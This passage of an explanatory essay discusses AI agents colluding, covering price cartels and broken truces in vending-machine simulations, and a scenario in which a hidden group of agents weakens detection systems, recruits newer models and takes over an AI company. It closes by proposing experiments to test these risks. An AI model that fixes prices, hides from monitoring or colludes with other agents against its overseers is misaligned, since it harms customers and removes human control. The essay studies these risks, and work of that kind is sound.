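Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation in which agents manage competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each from a different developer, ran their businesses for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

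Agents from different developers can agree on a cartel, but they don't reliably keep to it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI will make cartels far more stable because agents can punish cheats with "perfect commitment". The broken truces count against this argument. Today's language models have no such commitment unless someone builds it into their environment.

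A simple deposit might be enough to enforce a deal. Suppose each of the three sellers sells 100 bottles a week at $2.15 and earns $65. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 and takes all 300 sales earns $192, which is $127 more. If each seller had first put down a $150 deposit that it would lose for breaking the deal, cheating for a week would no longer pay. A deposit could also hold agents to a promise to protect customers, so the ability to enforce agreements doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

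The tendency to form cartels differs between versions of a model, even from one developer. Better alignment can evidently reduce it, but it may return in the next model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors but also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes later tests in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

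A process that automatically improves agents' performance can also make them better at cooperating against outsiders. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the pricing agents' instructions after seeing the results of each simulation. The agents' collusion became more stable and carried over to new markets.

### Could a group of agents capture an AI company?

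In August 2026, Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, described how cooperation among agents could lead to an AI takeover. In this scenario, a group of agents keeps itself running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. It weakens the systems meant to detect it and recruits newer, more capable models, trying to ensure that they serve the group. These models strengthen the group. As the company hands over more of its work, the group comes to control how the company develops future AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems, so the group could seize power over them too.

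Cotra's scenario links the feedback claim to the safety claim. In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine improves its successor, whereas in Cotra's scenario an unauthorised group of AI agents sets its successors' goals while people pay for the computing power. The scenario doesn't strictly require an intelligence explosion, since the group could take control of ordinary AI development.

Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, by about February 2027. She described the July attack as more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a takeover. This is her personal judgement, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance.

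Her argument needs at least five assumptions:

1. The agents want to keep the group going after their own tasks end.
2. They can stay hidden from people and from monitoring systems for long enough to matter.
3. Newer models join the group instead of ignoring or reporting it.
4. The company gives agents enough control over training and security for the group to shape later models.
5. People who find warning signs fail to stop the group in time.

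Some agents made sacrifices for the group in July, which provides some support for the first assumption. But a group that wants to get past a grader has no obvious reason to seize a company. Cotra would reply that it could gain such a reason if the agents' ambition and cooperation increased again by as much as they did last time.

Hiding would be harder than in July, when nobody was looking. A company could account for all its computing power and keep its test machines off the internet. But the July agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, so their success doesn't show how well they could hide. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra considers only securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants companies to stop training models that are motivated to cheat, under rules that apply to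 everyone.

The third assumption is the most open to doubt and the closest to Drexler's argument. The group would face its own alignment problem, since a new model might have different aims and could gain by reporting the group. But if each new model shared most of its training with the last, it might also share the tendency to treat requests from other agents as instructions. A company could reduce this risk by having a differently trained model review its agents' work. It could run another developer's openly available model on its own machines to avoid showing its secrets to a competitor, although that model might be too weak to follow the work.

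If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be 33%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Low odds for one group are not very reassuring, because companies keep training new models. Ten independent attempts at 3% each would give about a one in four chance that at least one succeeds. But the attempts would not be independent if the company learned from the ones it caught.

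### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The existing experiments each vary one or two conditions, usually with copies of one model or in a market where the owners want high profits. A better test would vary these conditions together. Groups of agents could bid to supply the hospital, and could earn more by agreeing to overcharge it. Some groups would be copies of one model, and others would mix models from several developers. In some runs, an agent that reported the scheme would earn more than one that kept quiet.

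Researchers would also vary who can enforce rules. In one version, sellers could leave deposits that they lose if they break a deal. In another, an auditing agent could cancel a sale, the kind of role that supporters of institutional alignment have in mind. Comparing this auditor with one that can only complain would be especially useful, because the agents that protested against cheating in DeepMind's experiment had no power to stop it.

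If mixed groups overcharge the hospital as often as groups of identical copies do, even when reporting is well rewarded, Drexler's conditions offer little protection. If a few honest agents reliably break up the schemes, restraint is at least possible among systems of that ability. Yudkowsky's argument concerns much more capable systems, so researchers would need to repeat the test with each new generation. His argument would gain support if the difference in overcharging between mixed and uniform groups kept shrinking as the models improved.

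Fixing prices is much less extreme than taking control of a company. Researchers could test Cotra's third assumption by placing a newly trained model in a simulated AI company where older agents are already breaking the rules together, and inviting it to join them. They could vary how closely its training resembled that of the older agents, what it stood to gain, and whether it could alert a person or stop the work on its own. They would count how often it joined, ignored or reported the group.
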